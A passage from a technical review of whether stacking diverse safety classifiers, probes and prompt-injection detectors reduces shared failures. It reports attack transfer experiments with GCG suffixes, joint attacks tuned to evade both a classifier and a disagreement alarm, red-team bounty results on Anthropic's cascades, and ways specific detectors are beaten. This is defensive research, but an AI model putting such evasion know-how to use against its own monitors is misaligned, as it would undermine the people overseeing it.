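where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how much ability matters for it, and $\Phi$ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. They then measured the correlation that remained after subtracting these predictions. When they reanalysed the two leaderboards from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, it was much smaller than the earlier methods implied. For some pairs, it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

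But the adjustment can hide real similarity, because the only evidence of a question's difficulty is how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost uncorrelated, because the method attributed their shared mistakes to the difficulty of the questions. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which answered those questions correctly. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation.

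On the leaderboard with mostly open models, some similarity remained. The models formed two clusters that seemed to match developer and model family, but did not match overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. So a model's origin probably matters, though less than the raw agreement suggests.

Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty and concluded that it mattered little, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. The teams may disagree partly because they defined difficulty differently. A definition based on the models' own mistakes will include some of their shared blind spots.

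### Shared data or shared difficulty

When the classifiers in a stack miss the same attack, the damage is the same whatever the cause, but what an operator can do about it depends on the cause. A classifier that reads only the answer can't catch an answer in code words, whatever data it was trained on. But if an attack is difficult only for classifiers trained on certain data, a classifier trained on other data can catch it.

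The refusal study separates these two causes better than the multiple-choice studies do, because it tests each response with and without one added sentence. The guard caught the original but missed the longer version. The harmful content was the same in both, so its difficulty can't explain the miss. The neutral sentences had much less effect on the guards trained on WildGuardMix, so the added length can't explain it either.

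The study also illustrates how the apparent difficulty of a case depends on the baseline. A harmful response that contains a refusal would look hard if the comparison included only WildGuard and its close relatives, but fairly ordinary once NVIDIA's guards were added.

### When a different architecture can't help

A different architecture can't make up for wrong labels. Suppose GPT-4 consistently labelled one kind of harmful response as harmless. An encoder, a generative guard and a probe trained on those labels would all learn to let such responses through, and the better each one fitted its training data, the more reliably it would do so. (A later section compares a probe and a classifier trained on the same data.)

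The refusals in WildGuardMix are a slightly different problem, since their labels may all be correct. The dataset lacks harmful responses that contain a refusal, so a guard that judges the content and a guard that passes anything with a refusal in it would do equally well on the refusals in training. Which rule a guard learns may then depend on its size, base model or training method. This could be why refusals flipped 16% of cases for one guard trained on this data and 38% for another. A new architecture might therefore reduce the flaw, but only by chance, because nothing in the data makes the right rule more likely to be learned.

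*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses missing examples mathematically, distinguishing errors caused by chance events in training, which retrained copies may not share, from errors caused by an unrepresentative dataset, which retraining on the same data won't fix. Suppose one example in 10,000 belongs to a rare type of attack that a classifier can learn only by seeing it. A random dataset of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none, because $0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$. In that case, every classifier trained on the dataset may miss the attack. If two classifiers are each trained on a separate random dataset, the chance that both datasets lack the attack falls to 14%.

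Real safety datasets, though, reuse prompts, and their makers often follow similar methods, so they are not separate random samples. A second dataset of any size would have the same gap as WildGuardMix if it took harmless responses only from models that refuse and harmful ones only from models that comply.

For this flaw, training data would be a better guide than design for choosing a pair of guards. Feng and colleagues report only separate rates for each guard, so the share of harmful responses on which refusals flip both verdicts is unknown. It could be as high as 16.0% for WildGuard and GuardReasoner 8B, which differ in base model and in whether they reason. It could be at most 5.6% for GuardReasoner 8B and Nemotron Safety Guard V2, which have the same base model but different training data. If the flips were independent, the shares would be 6.0% and 0.9%.

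## Does an attack made for one classifier fool a second?

Feng and colleagues added the same three refusals to every response, whichever guard they were testing. An attacker who has a copy of one classifier can instead adjust a prompt until that classifier misses it. The share of such prompts that also get past a second classifier is the quantity $q$ from the predictions about degeneracy. It is 1 for exact copies, and the theory predicts it is lowest for classifiers of different designs. Leong (2026) measured something close to $q$ in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*.

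### The attack and the alarm rule

The target was DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder with 86 million parameters, which Leong fine-tuned on WildGuardMix. It scores each prompt from 0 to 1 and flags those scoring 0.5 or above. The attack was GCG, an automated search that adds a string to a harmful prompt and keeps revising the string to lower the classifier's score. The string, here 20 tokens long, usually looks like gibberish. Of 100 attacked prompts, 49 ended below 0.5. Two of these had started below 0.5, so the attack worked on 47. The later tests used all 49, since the first classifier would let them all through.

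Three other classifiers then scored the 49 inputs. One was Text-Moderation, which has the same architecture and size as the target. Leong fine-tuned it on WildGuardMix too, but KoalaAI had already trained it to sort text into nine categories. The other two were the generative guards Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which have about 100 times as many parameters.

The alarm depends on how far the second classifier's score departs from the first's. If $s_A(x)$ is the first classifier's score for an input and $s_B(x)$ the second's, their disagreement is

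$$d(x) = |s_B(x) - s_A(x)|$$

Leong measured $d$ on unattacked inputs and set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile, so about 5% of those inputs would raise an alarm. If the second classifier were an exact copy of the first, $d$ would always be zero and no input would raise an alarm.

This rule detects when an attack has fooled one of the two classifiers, not whether a prompt is harmful. In a trial with two general-purpose OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, it raised an alarm on only 1 of 50 harmful prompts, because both models gave the prompts similarly high scores. These missing alarms do no harm, since the first model would block the prompts anyway. A missing alarm is dangerous only when both classifiers miss the attack.

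### How many attacks the second classifier caught

| Second classifier | Architecture | Alarms on the 49 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Text-Moderation | Same as the target | 46 (94%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | Different | 37 (76%) |
| Both of these | Mixed | 48 (98%) |
| Both, plus ShieldGemma | Mixed | 48 (98%) |

Of the 100 attacked prompts, 49 got past the first classifier, and Text-Moderation missed only 3 of those. Text-Moderation, which has the same architecture as the first classifier, did better than Llama Guard. Only one of these two partners flagged 13 of the inputs, and in 11 of those cases it was Text-Moderation.

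Only one input got past both Text-Moderation and Llama Guard. If their misses were independent, the expected number would be 0.7; the φ coefficient between their misses is about 0.05. A third classifier could have added at most one detection, so the levelling-off at 48 is weak evidence that the classifiers' detections overlap, though Leong interprets it that way.

The increase from 46 to 48 may also overstate the benefit of adding a second classifier. Letting either classifier veto an input adds false alarms, and Leong didn't raise the thresholds to offset them, so the pair could produce more false alarms than either classifier alone. Text-Moderation might have caught the two extra inputs by itself with a looser threshold.

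Strange text alone does not explain the alarms. When Leong replaced the optimised strings with 20 random tokens on the same 49 prompts, Llama Guard's alarm went off on 6 prompts, compared with 37 under the attack. The average disagreement was 0.21 with random text and 0.78 with the attack. The four classifiers form six pairs, and in the three that included the attacked encoder, the attack changed the disagreement significantly more than random text did. The other three pairs showed no detectable difference, so the attack mainly affected the classifier it was made for.

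### Why Llama Guard stayed silent on 12 inputs

The 12 cases that Llama Guard did not flag could be attacks that transferred, or prompts it would have scored low anyway. Leong separately tested transfer with 50 strings that had fooled the encoder. None moved Llama Guard's score across its threshold, though some lowered it, for example from about 0.99 to 0.81. With no successes in 50 tries, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. It could be higher if Llama Guard had already missed some of the 50 prompts before the attack, because those prompts could not count as successes. Leong doesn't report how many it had missed.

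Ordinary misses are therefore the more likely explanation for most of the 12. That would also explain why Text-Moderation did better. It was trained on the same examples as the target, so it probably recognised the same plain prompts as harmful, and it kept doing so when the attack lowered the target's score. Shared training data may have given several guards the same weakness to polite refusals, but it could have helped here, because an optimised string seems to exploit details of one model's weights rather than a gap in the training data.

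### The test of architecture

Leong also tested the effect of architecture directly, by comparing disagreement between an encoder and a generative guard with disagreement between two classifiers of the same family. Whether the pair came from different families accounted for 1.1% of the variance in disagreement ($p = 0.070$). The two encoders had the largest average disagreement of any pair, 0.90.

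This is weak evidence that architecture is unimportant. With $p = 0.070$, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result neither establishes an effect nor rules one out. The six pairs are also much less informative than six independent pairs would be, because they reuse the same four classifiers and the same prompts. Half of the pairs leave out the attacked encoder, so their disagreement is low for reasons unrelated to family. This adds variance and makes the share due to architecture look smaller.

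Only three pairs address the question, one with the same architecture and two with different architectures. Any peculiarity of Text-Moderation, such as its earlier training on nine categories, would therefore look like an effect of architecture. A better experiment would attack several targets and pair each with several classifiers of both kinds, all trained on the same data. It would also need a retrained copy of each target, which Leong didn't include.

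### Checkpoints from one training run

The study's closest equivalent to retrained copies is a set of checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Leong fine-tuned a larger encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, and saved it after 1, 3, 5 and 10 passes through the data. Leong then ran ten successful attacks through all four checkpoints, and 14 of the 40 scores were below 0.5.

The attack carried over in 2 of the 28 cases (7%) in which the checkpoint had flagged the prompt before the attack. The uncorrected rate is 14 of 40 (35%), but it includes 12 cases in which the checkpoint had already failed to recognise the prompt as harmful, scoring it below 0.5. An earlier version of the study concluded from the uncorrected figures that confident classifiers resist transfer, and Leong has withdrawn that conclusion.

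Even the corrected rate is a rough estimate, since it comes from ten prompts, and the true rate could plausibly be three times as high. But it is far below the 75% of highly successful fixed jailbreaks that carried over between models with the same base in the 150-model study. A string tuned to one set of weights can fail on a slightly different set, whereas a prompt that circulates because it works on many models is likely to work on a closely related one too.

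The samples are too small to distinguish the 7% for checkpoints from the 0% for Llama Guard. The two figures also come from different targets, so they can't show that changing the architecture reduces transfer further.

### When the attacker targets both classifiers

The protection was much weaker against an attacker who had the weights of both classifiers. Leong ran the search against two DeBERTa-v3-large checkpoints at once, lowering their average score. Of 20 prompts, 11 ended below both thresholds, but 7 of the 20 had started below the main target's threshold. Of the 13 prompts that both checkpoints had initially flagged, 6 (46%) got past both after the attack. In a smaller run in which the attacker ignored the second checkpoint, 1 of 6 did.

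With 13 prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 71%. A better attack might also succeed more often. This one ran for only 50 steps, against 250 in the transfer test on Llama Guard, and Leong notes that it combined information from the two models in a way that isn't strictly correct. More steps didn't obviously help, though, since extending the search to 200 on the first ten prompts left the same three unbeaten.

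Leong also simulated an attacker who tries to avoid the alarm as well as the first classifier. This attacker minimises

$$s_A + \lambda\,(s_B - s_A)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement counts. If the second classifier's score doesn't move, the expression is smallest when the gap between the scores is $1/(2\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 2$ the gap is 0.25, so if the second classifier is certain that the prompt is harmful and scores it 1, the first classifier's score settles at 0.75 and the prompt stays blocked. That happened often. In 14 of 20 attempts the first checkpoint still flagged the prompt at the end, and in 9 of these its score was between 0.745 and 0.758.

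This is a weakness of the attacker's formula more than a strength of the stack, because trying to keep the two scores together prevents the first from falling. The result also varied with the classifiers. On another pair of checkpoints, only 3 of 10 attempts ended with the prompt blocked, although those three all stopped near the predicted gap.

### The tokeniser hypothesis

Nobody has reported the same joint attack on classifiers of different architectures, such as this encoder with Llama Guard. Leong left it out because the two have different tokenisers, the components that cut text into tokens before a model reads it. Each model family usually has its own. A string of 20 tokens for DeBERTa becomes about 35 for Llama Guard, judging by 100 random strings. GCG replaces one token at a time. Replacing one token for one classifier can move several token boundaries for the other, so a change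 that helps against the first may undo progress against the second.

If this is right, mixing architectures would make joint attacks harder, even though it adds little protection against an attacker who ignores the second classifier. But Leong offers it only as a hypothesis, and measured the ratio on random strings, not on the attack strings. The hypothesis also can't explain why so few attacks carried over between the checkpoints, because they share a tokeniser. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports successful joint attacks on chat models with different tokenisers, so different tokenisers don't always prevent such attacks.

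### General-purpose models as the second classifier

Leong also asked 20 general-purpose language models to rate the risk of the 49 inputs from 0 to 1. In this test, a score of 0.5 or above from the second model raised the alarm, so the rule was the same as a veto. OpenAI's gpt-5.1 caught 46 of the 49 inputs and wrongly flagged 6 of 1,000 harmless prompts. The cheaper gpt-4o-mini caught 41 and wrongly flagged 7. Among the models with usable scores on harmless prompts, detection rates ranged from 49% to 96%.

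gpt-5.1 and the small Text-Moderation encoder caught the same number of attacks. However, Text-Moderation's threshold allowed false alarms on about 5% of unattacked inputs, while gpt-5.1's false alarm rate was 0.6%. These rates aren't strictly comparable because the rules and the harmless inputs differed, but the two classifiers might not tie if tested at equal false alarm rates.

Most of the general-purpose models gave a prompt about the same score with the attack string as without it, because they were judging the harmful request, which was still there in full. The attack transferred in 59 of 980 combinations of prompt and model, lowering the score from 0.5 or above to below 0.5. The most successful prompt worked on 8 of the 20 models.

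### How far the result extends

All of this evidence concerns one kind of attack, and a perplexity filter can catch some of the gibberish it produces. Leong tried two kinds of fluent attack on the same encoder, and both nearly always failed. Jailbreak templates worked 1% of the time. In the other attack, a language model rewrote 30 harmful prompts using the encoder's score as feedback. Only one fooled the encoder, and gpt-4o-mini gave it a risk score of 1. One success is too few to tell whether fluent attacks transfer.

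In a study of prompt injection, attacks written for one model worked better on a related model than on an unrelated one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG to write injections for the model Qwen3-4B, then tried them on other models. On tasks where the attack had worked at least some of the time, strings made for a single task succeeded 61% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 25% on the larger Qwen3-32B and 2% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models in a family share much of their training as well as their architecture and tokeniser, so we can't attribute the drop from 25% to 2% to architecture alone. These models were also carrying out tasks, not classifying text, but the result is still a reason to doubt that separate training is enough to make a related model a good second classifier.

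Attacks on toxicity classifiers transferred more often than Leong's did. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) replaced words in texts until small encoders misclassified them, then gave the altered texts to Llama Guard 2. They counted only texts that Llama Guard 2 had judged correctly before the changes. On a dataset of hate speech about minority groups, 31% to 42% of the toxic texts got past it. On a dataset of rude comments, the overall rate was only 2% to 3%, but Llama Guard 2 had recognised just 6.5% of the original toxic comments, so few of them could count as successful transfers.

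The difference from Leong's 0 of 50 may arise because an added string leaves the harmful request intact for the second classifier to detect, while replacing words can remove evidence that both classifiers rely on. Attacks that weren't made for any classifier can also get through. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that prompts developed against the chat model Llama 3.1 8B got past four guards from Meta and OpenAI about 82% of the time on average. Some of these may be ordinary misses, as some were with the checkpoints.

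Low transfer doesn't help an operator when the attacker wants guard models to block harmless requests, as in the attacks *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies. A veto stack would reject the request even if the attack fooled only one classifier, so every added classifier gives this attacker another target.

### Different training or different architecture?

Adding almost any second classifier with different weights helps greatly against an attacker who tunes gibberish to one classifier and ignores the rest. An exact copy would have caught none of the 49 inputs, while an encoder with the same architecture but different training caught 46. Different training may therefore be enough without a different architecture. This goes against the prediction that $q$ is clearly lower between designs than between retrained copies, but doesn't refute it, because Leong had no copy that differed only in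 its seed.

If only about 7% of these attacks carry over between checkpoints of one training run, switching to a different architecture can stop at most that 7%. A different architecture could help more against word replacements and fluent jailbreaks, which seem to transfer more often, so an operator would learn more from comparing retrained copies against different architectures on those attacks.

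## A probe with a classifier against two classifiers

The closest published comparison of a mixed pair with a matching pair comes from Anthropic. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues paired a fine-tuned language model with a smaller model of the same kind, and separately with a probe. The pair with the probe let fewer jailbreaks through.

All three members were Constitutional Classifiers. They are named after a "constitution", a list of written rules on what Claude may help with, which Anthropic uses to generate synthetic training conversations. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. The first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computation.

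### How the probe works

The probe reads Claude Sonnet 4, the model it protects. At each token $t$, it joins the activations from every layer into one long list $\psi_t$ and computes a score, which is higher for text that looks more harmful:

$$z_t = w\cdot\psi_t + b$$

Training sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and leaves Claude unchanged.

Each training exchange has a single label, but the probe must score every token so that it can stop an answer partway through. A harmful exchange may begin with a long harmless passage. If training raised the score of every token in such an exchange, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings.

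Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. They also gave each position a weight in training that depends on its averaged score $\bar z_t$:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

Suppose the averaged score is −3 during a harmless opening and 3 once the dangerous instructions begin. Each later position then gets about 400 times the weight of each early one ($e^6 \approx 403$), so training hardly changes the scores of the opening. In a harmless exchange, any false peak gets most of the weight, so training lowers it. In live use, a running average that favours recent tokens replaces the 16-token window, because it requires storing only one number.

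Both changes reduced the attack success rate, and combining them reduced it most. Reading fewer layers made the probe worse. When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of attacks got through.

The other two classifiers are separate language models that read the text of the exchange and compute their own activations. The "small" classifier is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the "extra-small" classifier is an internal Anthropic model about a third the size of Haiku. Fine-tuning changes how these models process text, whereas a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of activations the protected model has already computed. The probe and the small classifier therefore fit the original definition of degeneracy.

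### Comparing the two pairs

The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues left out anyone whose exchanges they had used for training. They set the threshold of every classifier and every pair to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and combined the members' scores with a weighted average:

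$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha)z_2$$

The probe by itself did better than the extra-small classifier and almost as well as the small one. The probe and the small classifier together had the lowest attack success rate, substantially below that of either alone. Adding the extra-small classifier to the small one helped only modestly.

Cunningham and colleagues also ranked the jailbreak attempts by each classifier's score and measured how closely the rankings agreed. The rankings from the probe and the small classifier agreed less than those from the two language models. This difference is in the direction that degeneracy theory predicts, but rank agreement is not the same measure as the failure correlation φ, because it also reflects differences in ranking among attacks that both members of a pair catch easily.

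The comparison also controls for differences that many others don't. Both pairs had the same total false alarm rate on WildChat, so the mixed pair didn't win by blocking more of it. The mixed pair also used less computation, because the probe adds almost none, while the extra-small classifier adds about a third to what the small one uses. The members learned from the same distribution of examples, so different training topics can't explain the result.

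The false alarm rates may not match on other traffic. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did, so an operator with many scientists among its users would have to raise the probe's threshold.

### Other explanations for the result

The probe may simply have been the stronger partner, since it beat the extra-small classifier even alone. A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the first classifier misses 10% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. An equal-weight average with a second classifier, at the same total false alarm rate, would miss:

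| Second classifier | Scores correlate at 0.8 | Scores correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% alone | 6% | 2.5% |
| Misses 20% alone | 10% | 4% |

At a correlation of 0.8, adding the weaker partner doesn't help, while adding the equally good one cuts misses by more than a third. So even if the probe and the extra-small classifier had been equally correlated with the small classifier, the probe could still have been the better partner.

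The probe and the small classifier also have different base models. The probe depends on Claude Sonnet 4, and the small classifier on Claude Haiku 4.5. Chang and colleagues found that chat models from separate pretraining runs have less similar weaknesses, so a text classifier built on Sonnet 4 might have complemented the Haiku classifier just as well as the probe did. Cunningham and colleagues used the scores of such a text classifier as training labels for the probe, but they report no pair that includes it.

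Those labels are another difference, since the language models were trained on plain "harmful" and "harmless" labels. The probe performed about as well when it was trained on plain labels, but its errors might then have been more like those of the language models.

The choice of attacks may also have favoured the probe. People wrote them before the comparison, and the earlier systems that Cunningham and colleagues describe used only text classifiers. If the attackers were working against those systems, they had reason to look for prompts that fool text classifiers but no reason to look for ones that fool a probe. Both language models would then miss some attacks that the probe catches. Anthropic argues that a model's activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output, but adaptive attacks have beaten other probes, as a later section describes.

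Cunningham and colleagues chose α for each pair on the same exchanges they used to compare the pairs. This flaw is less serious because it helped both pairs, and equal weights were almost as good for the probe and the small classifier, so tuning probably didn't decide the result. The small number of successful attacks is a greater concern. If 1.4% of 7,000 exchanges got past the probe, only about 100 attacks succeeded, and many of them may use the same few tricks.

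The most important missing comparison is with two versions of Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned with different seeds. Pairing them would have removed the difference in size and shown how much of the gain depends on a different design.

### The production system and its cost

Anthropic's production system also combines a probe with a classifier, arranged in a cascade. The probe runs first and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 that takes more compute. The final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%.

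If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first escalates a share $r$ of traffic, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + r\,c_2$$

An earlier cascade ran the extra-small classifier first and escalated about 10% of traffic to the small one. It used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the small classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that compute. When a probe replaces the extra-small classifier, the first stage's compute, $c_1$, is close to zero and the total falls to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

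A cascade is weaker than a veto stack in one respect. The second stage runs only on exchanges that the probe escalates, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold beats the whole system. Anthropic sets that threshold low enough that the probe escalates about 110 times as much traffic as the system finally flags.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four successive systems. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours. Nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight questions in that much detail.

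| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Live traffic flagged | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Extra-small, then small classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and small classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

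(The first row is Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which flagged less traffic than the original.)

The last two rows give only weak evidence of a difference between a matching pair and a mixed one. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would be about 12%.

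Other things also changed besides diversity. The earlier cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, while the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The production system flagged about 40% more traffic, which should catch more attacks whichever classifiers it uses. It also averaged two scores, whereas the earlier cascade used only its second stage for the final decision. Compared with the first two systems, the classifiers had newer base models, and Anthropic had changed the payments and half of the target questions.

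The count from paid attackers can also be low because they missed weaknesses. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Later tests on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used the same design to block help with cyberattacks when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The *System Card* (2026) includes interim results from the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers found a jailbreak that worked on single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long task.

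A public bounty tested another model, Claude Opus 4.8, with the same classifier and a probe trained on the same data. About 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task, and no universal one. But participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or go back a step after a block. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could go back. It completed 5% of tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

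These figures suggest that the system as a whole is hard to beat, but none of the tests replaced the probe with a second text classifier. Fable's wide safety margin would have reduced the attackers' success whichever design was used.

After the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable in June, Anthropic added a classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is for a technique Anthropic already knew about, and a new attack may succeed more often.

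Anthropic has since added a monitor that, like the probe, reuses the protected model's own computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which Claude writes a short safety assessment of each conversation straight after responding. At a 1% false alarm rate, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the most serious ones. Those percentages measure agreement with the classifier, not whether the two methods fail independently. Since June, self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is more relevant to diversity.

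### Cascades at Google and OpenAI

Kramár and colleagues tested a similar cascade for detecting cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe classifies the clear cases and passes the remaining 8% or so to a Gemini model prompted to judge them. The combination made fewer errors than either member alone, though the error bars are wide and overlap. It cost about a fiftieth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash on every request.

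Their results for separate types of attack give some idea of why combining the two might help:

| Type of attack | Probe misses | Gemini 2.5 Flash misses | Gemini 2.5 Pro misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak methods | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Requests within very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Short, plain requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
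| Requests rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

All three did worst on stories and gradual conversations, so some of the difficulty is shared. But the probe was better than Flash on the first two types and worse on the last two, much like designs A and B in the earlier example. Pro missed more than Flash on every type, so it had no comparable strength to add.

The probe and Flash fail on different types of attack even though the probe reads activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, so two safeguards can share an underlying model and still have different weaknesses. The difference could come from training as easily as from structure, because the probe learned from labelled examples and Flash was given only written instructions. The probe also wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, compared with 0.3% for Flash.

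OpenAI's cascade is less relevant to degeneracy. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast first stage checks whether the text concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, and a more compute-intensive classifier then checks for harm. The two stages do different jobs, so neither can compensate if the other fails.

Google already has the retrained copies that a better test would need, because Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds. For single probes, switching from the simplest design to the best one reduced errors about 13 times as much as choosing the best seed typically did. But pairing copies of one design with each other, and then with probes of another design, would measure how much a change of design adds to a stack.

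## Combining detectors of prompt injection

A detector of prompt injections has to determine whether text that should only supply information contains instructions to the model. It can't simply look for harm, because an injected instruction may be harmless in itself.

Harmless text often contains instructions too. In *Send a SCOUT First*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 105 such inputs, for example a document to be summarised that includes instructions for someone else. A DeBERTa encoder they trained wrongly flagged 42% of these, compared with 22% of harmless inputs without instructions. GPT-4o, prompted to judge the same inputs, wrongly flagged 3% of those with instructions and 1% of those without.

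False alarms are especially harmful for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, because an agent may read many tool outputs during one task and a single false alarm can stop the task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found that PIGuard, a published detector, gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 30% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. These false alarms would have stopped 60% of the tasks.

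In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the injections missed by two production detectors succeeded against the target models 39% to 44% of the time, about as often as the ones the detectors caught.

### Text and image detectors for web agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, tested ensembles of detectors for agents that browse websites. Their five text detectors were:

- known-answer detection, which asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text, and flags the text if the key doesn't come back
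- DataSentinel, a model fine-tuned for the same trick against a simulated attacker
- PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether the text contains a malicious instruction
- Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small encoder
- a simple classifier that reads an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text's meaning

The five image detectors were GPT-4o, the smaller model LLaVA with a prompt, a fine-tuned LLaVA, a classifier on image embeddings, and JailGuard, which alters an image in several ways and checks whether a model describes the versions differently.

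| Rule | Malicious texts caught | False alarms on text | Malicious images caught | False alarms on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 27.7% | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.2% |
| Any one flags (veto) | 30.8% | 1.7% | 49.8% | 13.8% |
| Majority flags | 5.9% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |

For text, the veto rule caught too few extra attacks to justify its added false alarms. It caught 305 of the 991 malicious texts, 31 more than PromptArmor alone, but raised false alarms from 3 to 46 among 2,707 harmless texts. The detectors' separate false alarms also add up to 46, so no two detectors flagged the same harmless text. Yet the other four together caught only 4% of the 717 attacks that PromptArmor missed. The rule works best when detectors share false alarms but not misses, and these detectors did nearly the opposite.

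Most of the shared misses came from two sources. The detectors together caught only 17 of 390 texts that manipulate the agent without an explicit instruction and 3 of 216 texts from malicious pop-ups.

The majority rule failed because known-answer detection and the embedding classifier caught no attacks. A majority of the five detectors therefore required the other three to all flag the same attack.

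Liu and colleagues didn't adjust the ensembles to equal false alarm rates, so the table can't show whether combining detectors works better than loosening the threshold of a single detector. The rates also apply to single pieces of text, and a page in one of their datasets held 6.7 comments or issue reports on average. If false alarms were independent, the text ensemble's false alarm rate of 2.5% per item would become about 15% per page.

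A detector's input sometimes mattered more than combining several detectors. GPT-4o caught 1% of the pop-up attacks when it read their text through PromptArmor, but 75% when it looked at screenshots. For instructions hidden in web forms, the text version caught 92% and the screenshot version 78%. An agent could run both kinds of detector, but Liu and colleagues didn't test them together.

### A vote among detectors with the same training data

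Zhang and colleagues also tried a majority vote among seven lightweight detectors, including their DeBERTa encoder. The vote missed 25.1% of attacks, compared with 23.1% for the encoder alone, but it reduced false alarms from 33% to 28%. Five of the seven detectors were trained on the same collection of attacks, and three of those five were simple classifiers using the same embeddings.

GPT-4o complemented the encoder better. It missed 9 of 42 attacks that misuse an agent's tools, all of which the encoder caught. On attacks hidden in long or complicated text, the encoder missed 36% and GPT-4o missed 14%. When the seven inexpensive detectors voted and GPT-4o judged the uncertain cases, the system missed 7.8% of attacks, compared with 11.8% for GPT-4o alone. But false alarms rose from 2.1% to 6.7%, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more inputs overall.

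Adding detectors didn't always help. The team's full system, which predicts which detectors to trust on each input, missed 6.3% of attacks. With two more detectors trained on the same collection, it missed 10.2% but raised fewer false alarms.

### A stack of unlike techniques

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes an open-source stack whose detectors differ much more in how they work. Some look for suspicious keywords. One compares the text with 187 known attack phrases as biologists compare protein sequences, allowing for inserted words and synonyms. Another measures writing style in successive stretches of 50 tokens and flags sudden changes, which may mean a second author added text. The stack also includes a DeBERTa classifier.

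The style and phrase detectors illustrate degeneracy well. On a test with blunt commands, many in capital letters, both caught the same six attacks that the keyword detectors missed. The style detector caught none of the politely worded attacks.

Each detector failed on inputs designed to beat it. The phrase detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after Munirathinam replaced its listed words with unlisted synonyms. The style detector ignores texts under 100 tokens, so it missed all 20 short attacks, but the full stack blocked them all.

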